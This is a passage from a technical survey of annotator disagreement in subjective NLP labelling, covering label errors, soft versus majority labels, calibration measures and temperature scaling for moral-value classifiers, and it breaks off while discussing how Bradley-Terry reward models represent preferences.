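Whether a label is an error also depends on what the developer asked for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guidelines. Descriptive guidelines ask annotators for their own views, so the dataset works like a survey. Prescriptive guidelines ask everyone to apply one stated view, such as a platform's content policy. If an annotator finds a slur harmless and labels it "not hateful", the label is correct under descriptive guidelines but may be an error under prescriptive ones.

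Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by randomly dividing 60 people into three groups, each of which labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

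The detailed guidelines reduced disagreement from 27.5% to 6.3%. If people slip equally often under both sets of instructions, slips can't have caused much of the original disagreement. Even if they caused all of the remaining 6.3%, each annotator would have slipped on only about 3% of tweets. At that rate, removing every slip would have lowered the short-definition group's disagreement only from 27.5% to about 24%.

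However, the experiment can't separate disagreement caused by unclear guidelines from disagreement caused by different values. Detailed rules clear up confusion, but they also get people to set aside views they still hold. Röttger and colleagues found no systematic difference between the tweets that divided the short-definition group and those that divided the personal-view group. They take this as a sign that people with little guidance fall back on their own opinions.

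The MFTC falls between the two kinds, because its creators asked annotators to be consistent without neglecting their own judgement. If one annotator sees purity in the cemetery tweet and another doesn't, neither has clearly broken a rule. Röttger and colleagues regard this middle ground as undesirable because the labels reflect neither a clear range of beliefs nor a single one.

### Asking annotators to check their own labels

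*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to counting errors directly. Four annotators judged whether one sentence implies another and explained their labels. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's explanations with the names removed. A label counts as an error if the annotators who chose it reject every explanation they gave for it.

In one item, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator wrote that the first implied the second, then rejected this label on review, as did the other three. Another wrote that the sentences contradicted each other because the price was 5 or 6 cents, then also rejected that label on review. Both labels are errors under the definition, although two of the other annotators accepted the second.

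Annotators rejected or were unsure about 11% of their own explanations. By the definition above, 129 of the 878 different labels on the 500 items, or 15%, were errors. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only the labels that the annotators who gave them still accepted, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, so that ratio fell by about a quarter, from 0.65 to 0.50. Keeping only labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised alpha to 0.69 and cut the ratio to about half its original value. This second reduction is a poor estimate of error, because removing labels that other people reject is bound to increase agreement.

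Even the lower figure could be too high or too low. Annotators read one another's explanations before judging their own, so some may have changed their minds because a colleague was persuasive. But someone who had misunderstood the task would probably defend the same mistake a month later. The items also came from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the results don't show how common errors are in ordinary data.

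Software is not yet a good substitute for this procedure. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested methods that detect label errors from how a model's predictions change during training. These methods did much worse than GPT-4 at identifying the labels that annotators had withdrawn, and GPT-4 did worse than people. A developer who filters labels by a model's confidence may therefore discard many valid minority readings.

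Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used the same data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* to estimate where the differences came from. Their statistical model predicts whether a judge will accept an explanation and estimates how much the chance of acceptance varies between items, explanation writers, judges and writer-judge pairs. Of the variation it assigns to these four sources, 49% is between judges, 40% between items, 10% between writer-judge pairs and 1% between writers.

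Chew and colleagues conclude that the task involves individual interpretations more than one shared truth. The evidence for that is limited. Variation between judges shows that some are stricter than others, but not that they read the sentences differently. The pairs include each annotator judging their own explanations, so some of the variation between pairs may occur only because people tend to approve of what they wrote. Two annotators may also agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training, as the researchers point out. With only four annotators, one unusual person can change the result considerably.

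Annotators disagreed more about ambiguous items, but the odds that they rejected their own label a month later were about a third lower on those items. This suggests that people who disagree about an ambiguous sentence usually still believe their reading a month later, rather than having made a slip. It is not an independent test, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves.

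### Do annotators miss moral content?

Errors that all annotators share don't show up as disagreement. Skorski and Landowska argue that people often miss moral content, and that language models can find much of it.

Their data contain over 250,000 annotations of more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news extracts. They asked three language models from 2024 and 2025 whether each text expressed each of the five moral foundations. They then added the models' answers to the human annotations, one model at a time, and used a variant of the Dawid-Skene method to estimate error rates for the models and the human annotators. On average, the models missed a foundation in 19.4% of the texts that expressed it, while people missed it in 52.7%. However, the models wrongly marked a foundation as present in 16.1% of the texts that didn't express it, compared with 10.1% for people. The estimates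 for purity in the MFTC were as follows.

| Annotator | Real cases missed | Other tweets wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.8% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.7% | 3.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.1% | 9.2% |

To check these results, Skorski and Landowska gave an independent expert selected posts in which a language model had marked much more moral content than human annotators had. The expert agreed with the model in most cases. The published examples include posts in which no annotator had marked any moral content.

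The expert reviewed only cases where the models had marked more moral content than people had, so the check could find content that people had missed but not content that only people had marked. It also can't give a miss rate for the whole corpus, which would require a random sample.

The expert's verdict is also hard to reconcile with the estimated error rates. If 6% of tweets express purity, which is roughly what the human error rates imply for the MFTC, three average annotators would all leave purity unmarked on about 761 of every 1,000 tweets. Only about 12 of those would express it. Claude would mark about 103 of the 761, and 11% of its marks would be correct, compared with 13% for Llama and 24% for DeepSeek. The expert's cases may have been unusually clear, since the models had marked much more in them than people had. If they weren't, either the statistical method underestimates how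 much moral content there is, or the expert has a broader idea of moral content than the annotators.

One published example supports both possibilities. A commenter calls a therapist's breach of confidence "immoral and extremely disrespectful", and no annotator marked a moral foundation. This looks like a human mistake, but if the comment comes from the Reddit corpus, the annotators may have labelled it "thin morality", the label for moral judgements that draw on no particular foundation, which the comparison of five foundations would leave out. Claude marked all five, including purity because the comment treats confidentiality as sacred, which seems a stretch. Under the MFTC's guidelines, annotators were to avoid unfounded speculation about what an author meant, so people who left out a label like purity may have been following instructions.

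One expert can show that a reading is defensible and can catch an obvious omission. More judges are needed to show that most people, or other experts, would accept the reading. These judges should label the posts without knowing which labels came from a model.

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) compared several experts. Its corpus contains 11,503 short German passages from sources such as parliamentary debates, newspapers and Wikipedia discussions. Annotators decided whether each passage was a "moralization", which uses a moral value to support a demand. For example, a speaker might call for stricter laws to protect people from racist violence.

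Three experts and two students from the project labelled the same 150 passages. The experts agreed with one another more than the students did, which suggests that some disagreement disappears as people learn the definition. The experts also marked more passages, 38% on average compared with 23% to 24% for the students. This probably doesn't explain their higher agreement, because they scored higher on both kappa and PABAK, and marking more passages usually lowers PABAK. But the experts had worked together for over a year, so they may have learned one another's habits as well as the definition.

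Language models marked 59% of the passages, but their labels matched the students' labels better than they matched the experts'. The expert in Skorski and Landowska's check sided with language models, but this result is a reason not to assume that experts generally will.

The corpus also shows that annotators can agree with each other and still miss many positive cases. Two annotators first sorted every passage independently, with a kappa of 0.71, and an expert settled their disagreements. Three experts then rechecked the negative passages in the test set and found 278 more moralizations, about 39% of the test set's final total. Some of these additions are debatable. In the finished corpus, 73 of the 150 shared passages (49%) are labelled as moralizations, compared with 38% when the experts labelled them independently. Because the experts rechecked only the negatives, the review could add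 positive labels but not remove any.

Becker and colleagues found that missing context was one reason models and people differed. In some five-sentence extracts, it was impossible to tell whether the writer was moralizing. The study didn't test whether longer extracts would help. A developer could test this by giving half of the annotators the surrounding text and comparing agreement within each group, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from missing context.

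A classifier's mistakes offer another way to examine minority labels. In *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on different combinations of the MFTC's seven topics. They report that at least one annotator agreed with the model in the large majority of cases, but these include correct predictions, with which at least half of the annotators agree by definition. Among the errors alone, at least one annotator agreed with the model in 50% to 80% of cases, depending on the training and test topics.

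If a model can predict an outvoted annotator's label for a tweet outside its training data, that label probably wasn't a random mistake. But some matches will happen by chance, especially for a common label such as "nonmoral". If three annotators each chose a label for a random 30% of tweets, one of them would have chosen it on 56% of the tweets where it had no majority. Liscio and colleagues' figures would be better evidence of real minority readings if they exceeded a chance rate calculated separately for each label.

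### Answers without a preference behind them

All four sources assume that the annotator had a view of the item. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often false when people rate chatbot responses. Over decades, survey researchers have found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, partly to be cooperative. In a 1964 study of American public opinion, Philip Converse found that people's answers to political questions had little relation to the answers they had given to the same questions earlier. Psychologists have also found that people often form a preference when asked for one, based on whatever comes to mind.

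Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. It is neither a slip, because there was no correct answer for the annotator to miss, nor a difference in values. Relabelling would replace it with another arbitrary answer, and a soft label would count it as somebody's view. A preference formed on the spot contains more information than a non-attitude. If someone prefers response A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A.

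Ghafouri and colleagues studied people who rated the same or similar items more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations, the same person's ratings of nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). In 44 of the cases with such a gap, both the prompt and the response were identical. The researchers classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as problems with the rating process and one as a real but unsettled preference. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

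The 57% covers only cases selected for large gaps, so it doesn't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of the content. They call a changed rating a non-attitude if the exchange offers no plausible basis for a preference, as with a greeting, and a preference formed on the spot if the exchange raises competing considerations. But a careless annotator could produce the same ratings in both cases. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, which makes carelessness less likely as a general explanation but doesn't rule it out in a particular case.

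In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings for pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and found that the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Consistent annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than inconsistent ones, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But the scale may explain some of this. Someone who rates most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the consistent group would include many harsh raters even if harsh and lenient raters had equally stable views.

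Letting annotators decline to answer is a simple way to reduce labeling errors. VariErr's annotators could choose "I don't know" when no label seemed suitable, and they did so 331 times, or about one time in six. Without that option, they would have had to choose a label each time.

### Estimating the shares

None of these studies divides the disagreement about moral labels among all four sources, and results from different tasks can't simply be added together. In VariErr, errors that annotators later recognised accounted for about a quarter of the disagreement. In the hate-speech experiment, slips accounted for little of the disagreement, while detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of it. Slips therefore probably cause only a minority of disagreement among attentive annotators, and much of the rest probably depends on how precisely the developer has defined the task.

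The share of disagreement that comes from values is much less certain. In the MFTC, the best evidence that this share is substantial is that a model predicts labels better when given the annotators' identities, but conventions within each annotation team could explain some of that improvement. The share that comes from ambiguity is no easier to measure from existing data. Simple features of the text explain only 3% to 18% of the variation in disagreement, and none of these studies tested the effect of adding context.

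Even a low rate of slips can produce a large share of the marks for a rare value. If 2% of tweets express purity and annotators slip on 3% of tweets, the highest rate that the hate-speech experiment suggests, about 60% of the purity marks would be slips. The actual share would be lower if, as is probable, annotators add a label by mistake less often than they leave one out. But a developer can't assume that a slip rate estimated for the whole corpus holds for purity, and would need to have annotators relabel or review enough purity tweets to measure it separately.

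## Accuracy on each value and calibration

Several methods for improving a model's decisions also distort its probabilities. Class weighting inflates them for rare values, and training on majority labels pushes them towards 0 or 1 even on texts that readers disagree about. Whether improving decisions on each value must worsen calibration depends partly on what the probabilities are supposed to match.

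### Correct predictions or annotators' votes

Suppose 60% of readers see loyalty in each of 100 tweets, and a model gives loyalty a probability of 0.6 on every tweet. If enough readers label each tweet, the majority label is always loyalty. Measured against that label, the model is right every time but underconfident by 40 percentage points, even though its probability exactly matches the share of readers who see loyalty.

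Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue from this conflict that majority labels are the wrong standard for calibration on tasks that divide people. In their view, a classifier that predicts exactly how people vote should count as perfectly calibrated. They tested the usual measure on part of ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with 100 human judgements each, by treating the real vote shares as a classifier's predictions. This classifier always picked the majority answer, but its average confidence was only 0.75, so its calibration error was 0.25. An ordinary RoBERTa model, which was right on 74% of the pairs, had an error of 0.14 and so counted as better calibrated than the classifier that matched the votes exactly.

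The argument is convincing when the annotators' task is to give their own views. When their task is to apply a single policy, a developer may reasonably want to know how often the model applies it correctly, and a prediction of 0.6 on a clear violation is an error even if 40% of annotators missed the violation.

Value corpora hide much of the conflict because each text has so few votes. If three random readers label each of the 100 tweets, at least two choose loyalty on only about 65, so a prediction of 0.6 looks nearly right by either standard. For any group of texts with the same true share of votes for a value, the chance that most of three random readers choose that value is within about 10 points of that share.

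### Measuring the gap

The usual measure of calibration to correct predictions is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the answer the model picked, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = ∑ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here *n* is the number of predictions in the bin and *N* is the total number. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction *p* and either the majority label or the share *q* of annotators who chose the label.

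Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For a yes-or-no label, it is |*p* − *q*|. The entropy calibration error compares only how spread out the two distributions are:

entropy error = *H*(*p*) − *H*(*q*)

*H* is entropy, so a negative result means that the model's predictions show less uncertainty than the annotators' labels. The table shows these measures for the 100 tweets, whose majority labels come from many readers.

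| Probability given to loyalty | ECE against majority labels | Brier score against vote shares | Total variation distance | Entropy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.39 | −0.62 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0 |

The last row shows why entropy error is not enough by itself. A model that reverses the annotators' split has the same entropy as the annotators but predicts the wrong majority label.

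Baan and colleagues favour total variation distance partly because it applies to a single text and needs no bins. However, with only a few votes per text, it can favour predicting 0 for a rare value, as Manhattan distance can. The Brier score doesn't have this problem. With *m* random votes per text, its expected value is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)/*m*, where *p* is the predicted share and *q* is the true share. The second term doesn't depend on *p*, so the best prediction is still the true share.

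Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, keep ECE but count a prediction as correct if it matches one annotator's label, drawn at random for each item. They average the error over 100 draws. A model that gives loyalty 0.6 on the example tweets would then be right 60% of the time and have an error of 0.

### A calibrated model that has learned nothing

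A model can easily be well calibrated without using the text. In the MFTC, 9.33% of annotations mark purity. A model that gives every tweet a purity probability of 0.0933 is 90.67% confident that purity is absent and is right 90.67% of the time, so its ECE against individual annotations is 0. However, it never marks purity at a threshold of 0.5, and it marks every tweet at any threshold below 0.0933.

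A more useful model than the constant prediction might give a probability of 0.6 to the tenth of annotations most likely to mark purity and 0.037 to the rest. If both numbers match the observed frequencies, this model is also perfectly calibrated, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.62. A developer who reports only ECE can't distinguish the two models, because ECE is zero for both. The Brier score against individual annotations is 0.085 for the constant prediction and 0.056 for the useful model, because it measures how well a model separates cases as well as how well its probabilities match the frequencies.

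### Majority labels against soft labels on three value corpora

Falk and Lapesa made the most direct comparison of majority and soft labels for values. They trained RoBERTa on the Touché23-ValueEval arguments, the Reddit corpus (MFRC) and the MFTC, using either majority labels or a soft-label loss. The table lists majority-label results first and soft-label results second. Higher is better in the last three rows.

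| Measure | Human values (Touché23) | MFRC | MFTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.134 → 0.122 | 0.113 → 0.103 | 0.119 → 0.117 |
| Jensen-Shannon measure | 0.165 → 0.142 | 0.122 → 0.124 | 0.139 → 0.153 |
| Entropy error (annotators minus model) | −0.144 → −0.068 | 0.109 → −0.087 | 0.076 → −0.099 |
| Correlation of entropies | 0.155 → 0.253 | 0.291 → 0.407 | 0.505 → 0.535 |
| Macro F1 on majority labels | 0.639 → 0.634 | 0.730 → 0.712 | 0.828 → 0.821 |
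| F1 for the worst-served fifth of annotators | 0.519 → 0.526 | 0.665 → 0.620 | 0.540 → 0.547 |

On all three corpora, soft labels brought the predictions closer to the votes on average and lowered macro F1. Neither effect is large. On the MFTC, the improvement in distance is no bigger than the variation between training runs.

The Jensen-Shannon measure, another way to compare two distributions, got worse on the MFTC. The published figures are probably square roots of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, because several exceed the total variation distance, which the divergence itself can't do when both use their usual scale from 0 to 1. With the square root, a prediction of 0.1 for a value that nobody marked counts 2.7 times as much as a ten-point error on an evenly split text, whereas total variation distance counts them equally. Soft training may therefore have improved the predictions on divided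 texts while leaving small probabilities on values that no annotator marked.

The entropy errors fit that explanation. Falk and Lapesa subtract the model's entropy from the annotators', the reverse of Baan and colleagues' order, so a positive figure means the model is overconfident. On both moral-foundations corpora, soft labels turned overconfidence into excess uncertainty. This was clearest on Reddit comments that the annotators agreed on, where the soft-label model remained unsure. Falk and Lapesa suggest stopping training earlier or using a loss that treats texts the annotators agree on differently from those they dispute.

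The class weights that Falk and Lapesa used for both models may have contributed too. In the ideal case, a weight of 10 turns a true share of 2% into a prediction of 17%, which looks like uncertainty about a text on which nearly everyone agrees. They also kept the version of each model with the highest macro F1 on validation data, which measures the model's decisions but not the accuracy of its probabilities. The soft-label results therefore do not isolate the effect of soft labels on calibration.

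Falk and Lapesa also trained five copies of RoBERTa on majority labels, from different random starting points, and averaged their probabilities, but trained only one copy on soft labels. Averaging several networks usually improves both accuracy and calibration, so some of the F1 lost with soft labels could come from using one network instead of five, and the benefit of soft labels for calibration could be larger than it appears in the table.

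The drop for the worst-served annotators of the Reddit corpus matters because advocates of soft labels hope to serve dissenters better. But that corpus has only five annotators, so the lowest fifth is probably one person. The MFTC figures for individual annotators are puzzling. Each annotator helped to determine the majority label, yet it has an average F1 of only 0.650 against each annotator's own labels, while RoBERTa trained on majority labels has 0.733.

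Falk and Lapesa also trained Flan-T5, a language model that answers in text. They trained one version on majority labels, another to state how many of 30 annotators would choose each value, and a third on every annotation as a separate example. They sampled 30 answers per text to get probabilities from the versions that answered yes or no.

Stating a number of annotators helped on the MFTC, where macro F1 rose from 0.681 to 0.788 and total variation distance fell from 0.154 to 0.118. Both measures got worse on the Reddit corpus. On the human values, F1 rose slightly but the distance grew. These results show no consistent tradeoff between accuracy and calibration. Even the largest gain is uncertain, because the majority version's F1 on the MFTC varied by 0.181 between runs.

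The version trained on every annotation had an F1 of 0.463 on the MFTC, and its predictions were far too uncertain. Since individual annotations and soft labels give the same target on average, the training or sampling method is a more likely cause of these results than the use of disagreement.

This Flan-T5 experiment also shows that an average can make a model look better calibrated than it is. On the Reddit corpus, the version that output a number had an almost perfect average entropy error of 0.002, but its entropy correlated with the annotators' at only 0.202. Its predictions were too certain for some comments and too uncertain for others, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

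### Uncertain about the same texts as people

A model can have the right amount of uncertainty on average but be uncertain about the wrong texts. To see what the models' uncertainty depended on, Falk and Lapesa repeated their regression on features such as length, readability and emotion, but predicted the models' entropy instead of the annotators'.

| Source of the uncertainty | Human values (Touché23) | MFRC | MFTC |
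|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 2.9% | 9.7% | 18.0% |
| RoBERTa, majority labels | 11.7% | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| RoBERTa, soft labels | 6.5% | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| Flan-T5, majority labels | 16.6% | 18.3% | 4.4% |
| Flan-T5, number of annotators | 4.9% | 7.9% | 17.8% |

The percentages show how much of the variation in uncertainty the features explain. On the human values, the features explain more of the variation in every model's uncertainty than in people's disagreement. Some of that difference is expected, since a model's entropy, unlike a measure based on three votes, doesn't depend on who happened to vote.

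For the human values, people disagreed more about longer texts, but the models trained on majority labels were less uncertain about them. The models trained on disagreement were more uncertain about longer texts. Falk and Lapesa conclude that calibrated models resemble people in what makes them uncertain. However, their ranking of the models, which compares the size and direction of each feature's effect, supports this mainly for the Flan-T5 version that output a number of annotators. RoBERTa with soft labels, which they judged the best model overall, was on average the least like people of the five models.

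### What an average hides about rare values

Averages over all texts are especially likely to hide errors on rare values. Suppose every annotator marks purity in the same 20 of 1,000 tweets and nobody marks it in the others. A model gives purity a probability of 0.10 on those 20 tweets, which is 90 percentage points too low, and 0.01 on the rest. Its average distance from the votes is still only 0.028. All its predictions are at least 90% confident that purity is absent, so they fall in a single bin, and its ECE is below 0.01.

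If the developer marks every tweet to which the same model gives a probability above 0.05, precision, recall and F1 are all 1. A model's accuracy on a rare value can therefore be very different from its calibration on that value, and an average over twenty values would show neither.

A model that gives every value a probability of 0 also scores fairly well. Its total variation distance on each value equals the average share of annotators who marked that value. The base rates for the MFTC's five foundations average 15%, so this model would score about 0.15. RoBERTa scores 0.117 to 0.119. The comparison is rough because RoBERTa's scores include the nonmoral label, but it suggests that much of a good score comes from values that are clearly absent.

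Developers can instead report errors for each value, using only texts where the model's prediction for that value is above, say, 0.1. Choosing texts by their votes would bias the measured error. Suppose 20% of readers would see betrayal in any given text, and three readers vote on each one. Among texts with at least one vote for betrayal, an average of 41% of the votes are for betrayal, so a correct prediction of 0.2 would look 21 points too low.

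Restricting the texts leaves few for measuring calibration. If a perfectly calibrated model gives purity a probability of 0.3 on each of 40 test tweets, the expected number of purity tweets is 12, but anything from about 6 to 18 (15% to 45%) would be unsurprising. Estimating the frequency to within 5 percentage points would take about 320 tweets with that prediction. The Reddit corpus has 323 comments with purity as the majority label, so a test set of one fifth of the corpus would contain about 65, spread over all levels of confidence.

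ECE is also biased in small samples because it counts chance deviations as errors. In the bin of 40 tweets, a perfectly calibrated model would appear off by about 6 points on average. Wider bins reduce this bias but let overestimates and underestimates within a bin cancel. For a rare value, a developer should report each figure with the number of positive labels and an interval that reflects that number.

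### Correcting the probabilities after training

A developer can repair miscalibrated probabilities without retraining the model. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides the model's scores by a number *T* before converting them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no label, a score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95. With *T* = 2, the score becomes 1.5 and the probability falls to 0.82. The developer picks the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy on separate labelled data.

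Fitting the temperature to majority labels can worsen the model's calibration against individual annotators' labels. Tao and colleagues show this with artificial data that includes a cluster of points on which annotators split 70 to 30. The majority label is the same for the whole cluster, so the best temperature for majority labels was 0.62, which made the model more confident. Its ECE against majority labels fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, while its ECE against random annotators rose from 6.3% to 9.6%. They also prove that disputed items on which the model's confidence already exceeds the share of votes pull the temperature down when it is fitted to majority labels and up when it is fitted to vote shares.

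The same effect appears in real data. Baan and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE on ChaosNLI from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced the total variation distance between its predictions and the annotators' label distributions only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling produced fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones. A single temperature treats two texts the same if the model gives them the same score, even if annotators agree on one and disagree on the other.

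*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted to majority labels with temperatures fitted to vote shares, for nine combinations of model and dataset. Vote shares gave a better Brier score in all nine. The difference averaged 0.079 on sentence pairs and only 0.003 on photographs of objects, about which people disagree less. Isotonic regression, which replaces the temperature with a flexible rising curve, had the same weakness when fitted to majority labels. But Dogah fitted the majority-label temperature on a separate validation set and the vote-share temperature on half of the test set. The sentence pairs in that test set come from a collection of unusually divisive items, so part of the difference may come from fitting to text similar to the test text.

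Tao and colleagues avoid that problem by fitting every correction on one half of ChaosNLI and testing it on the other. The table shows ECE against random annotators, in percentage points, for two models. "By class" is the average error across the three possible answers.

| Correction | RoBERTa, overall | RoBERTa, by class | DeBERTa, overall | DeBERTa, by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.79 | 18.61 | 35.97 | 24.02 |
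| One temperature, majority labels | 10.55 | 7.30 | 11.63 | 8.48 |
| One temperature, vote shares | 3.22 | 4.62 | 3.45 | 6.53 |
| One temperature per class, vote shares | 3.46 | 5.13 | 3.91 | 6.46 |
| Scale and offset per class, vote shares | 2.66 | 2.43 | 3.17 | 3.18 |
| Isotonic regression on the top answer, vote shares | 2.65 | 6.24 | 2.15 | 7.20 |

Changing the target from majority labels to vote shares removed about 70% of the overall error that remained after ordinary temperature scaling. A single randomly chosen annotation per item worked about as well as the full shares (overall errors of 2.82 and 3.20, respectively), so the developer doesn't need 100 votes per item. One annotation is enough because a single temperature is easy to estimate from 1,500 items and the randomness in the labels averages out. A corpus with three annotators per text therefore has enough votes, as long as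 its creators published the individual annotations.

Isotonic regression has the lowest overall expected calibration error (ECE) in the table, but the highest error by class among the methods that used vote shares. It corrects only the confidence in the top answer and leaves the other probabilities poorly matched to the votes. For a rare value, the top answer is nearly always "absent", so a developer who chose a correction method by overall ECE could pick the one that is worst for that value.

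### A separate correction for each value

Calibrating with a single temperature works less well for value classifiers than for language inference, because most values have probabilities near 0. Raising the temperature moves every probability towards one half. With *T* = 2, a purity prediction of 0.02 becomes 0.125. If the model is overconfident about care, which supplies most of the positive labels, a temperature that corrects this overconfidence could make purity appear about six times as common as it is.

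Temperature scaling also can't undo class weighting. When full balancing turns a true probability of 0.30 into 0.81, the score becomes positive, and dividing a positive score by any temperature leaves it positive. The corrected probability can approach one half but never reach 0.30. The developer needs an offset as well as a scale:

corrected score = *a* × score + *b*

If weighting has shifted a model in the ideal way, *a* is 1 and *b* is minus the logarithm of the weight, so *b* is −2.3 in the purity example. Tao and colleagues' results also support using an offset. Giving each class its own temperature hardly changed the errors by class, while giving each class a scale and an offset roughly halved them.

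An offset is hard to estimate from few positive labels. At a base rate of 3%, 300 validation texts contain about nine positives, which leaves enough uncertainty in the offset to double or halve the odds, even if the scale is known. Scales and offsets fitted to different samples of 300 texts could therefore give very different probabilities for purity. Isotonic regression would be even less stable because it fits the sample more flexibly. A reasonable compromise is to use one scale for all the values and pull each rare value's offset towards the average, by an amount that depends on how many positives that value has.

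Tao and colleagues also propose a correction for developers who have only majority labels. They measure the average probability that the model assigns to answers other than the majority one, spread that amount evenly over all the answers, and fit the temperature to the resulting labels. For RoBERTa, this reduced the error from 10.55 with ordinary temperature scaling to 4.16. However, the method assumes that the probability the model assigns to non-majority answers is about as large as the annotators' disagreement, and it gives rare and common values equal shares of that probability.

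A correction for each value can still be wrong for particular groups of readers, and only a method that uses information about the groups, such as multicalibration, can detect the error.

### Which part of the trade-off remains

Corrections with a positive scale keep the texts in the same order for each value, so they can't lower the best F1 that the developer can reach by choosing a threshold. The threshold does have to move with the probabilities; with *T* = 2, a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.33. To this extent, the developer can improve decisions without worsening calibration. Yeste and Rosso, for example, improved their results by tuning the threshold, without changing the probabilities.

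Some of the F1 that Falk and Lapesa's soft-label models lost may be recoverable in the same way, since Falk and Lapesa report no threshold tuning. Suppose a model can't distinguish between ten tweets, of which six got two of three annotator votes for care and four got none. Trained on majority labels, the model predicts 0.6 for every tweet, so at a threshold of 0.5 it marks care on all ten and is right on six. Trained on soft labels, it predicts 0.4, so at the same threshold it marks none and is right on four. With a threshold below 0.4, the soft-label model would also mark all ten and match the majority-label model.

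Training on disagreement doesn't always lower accuracy. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, collected about six new annotations for each of a set of handwritten digits. They compared soft labels with majority labels from the same new annotations, so that corrected mistakes couldn't explain the result. On digits that divided the annotators, soft labels that gave "unsure" answers half weight raised the accuracy of three small networks by 0.9 to 3.9 percentage points. They found the greater benefit in calibration on difficult digits. *Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration* (2026) reports a similar pattern for subjective ratings, where training on the full distribution improved calibration and predictive performance was competitive or better. For values, Parappan and Henao improved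 both accuracy and calibration by adding information about groups, though some of that information came from the reasons for the labels.

The two targets still conflict when they rank texts differently. In another group of 20 tweets that the model can't distinguish, seven have two votes for care and 13 have one. Their average share is 0.45, but only 35% have care as the majority label. The ten tweets in the previous example have a lower average share, 0.40, but 60% have care as the majority label. A soft-label model ranks the 20 tweets above the ten, so every threshold that marks the ten also marks the 20. A model trained on majority labels can separate the two groups, but its probabilities miss the annotators' shares by 20 points on the ten tweets and 10 points on the 20. Because the two models rank the groups in opposite orders, rescaling one model's predictions can't produce the other's.

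The model could serve both purposes by predicting the chance of each number of votes, from none to three. For the ten tweets, it would give a 40% chance of no votes and a 60% chance of two. The developer could then report disagreement using the expected share, 0.4, and decide on the label using the chance of a majority, 0.6. This would be necessary less often with better models, because the chance that three random readers produce a majority always rises with the true share. A model that could distinguish every text's true share would therefore rank the texts the same way for both purposes.

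## What these choices do to reward models

A classifier of values can give each value its own probability, but a reward model gives each response a single score. The reward model can therefore represent annotators' disagreements only through differences between scores, whatever the disagreements were about.

### One gap, two meanings

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

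P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ))

where *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the two scores. If a share *q* of annotators prefer A, the cross-entropy loss is smallest when the gap between the scores is ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). That is 1.39 for a share of 80%, 0.41 for 60% and 0 for an even split. With majority labels, training keeps widening the gap in the first two cases, beyond what the votes justify.

Soft labels correct the size of the gap, but a gap of 1.39 could still mean either that everyone slightly prefers A and would choose B one time in five, or that four people in five love A and the fifth finds it appalling. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap. A pair of responses that divides people therefore looks the same as a pair of nearly equal quality.

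### How a minority's objection gets lost

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when the model's input omits something that affects people's answers, such as who they are, the Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

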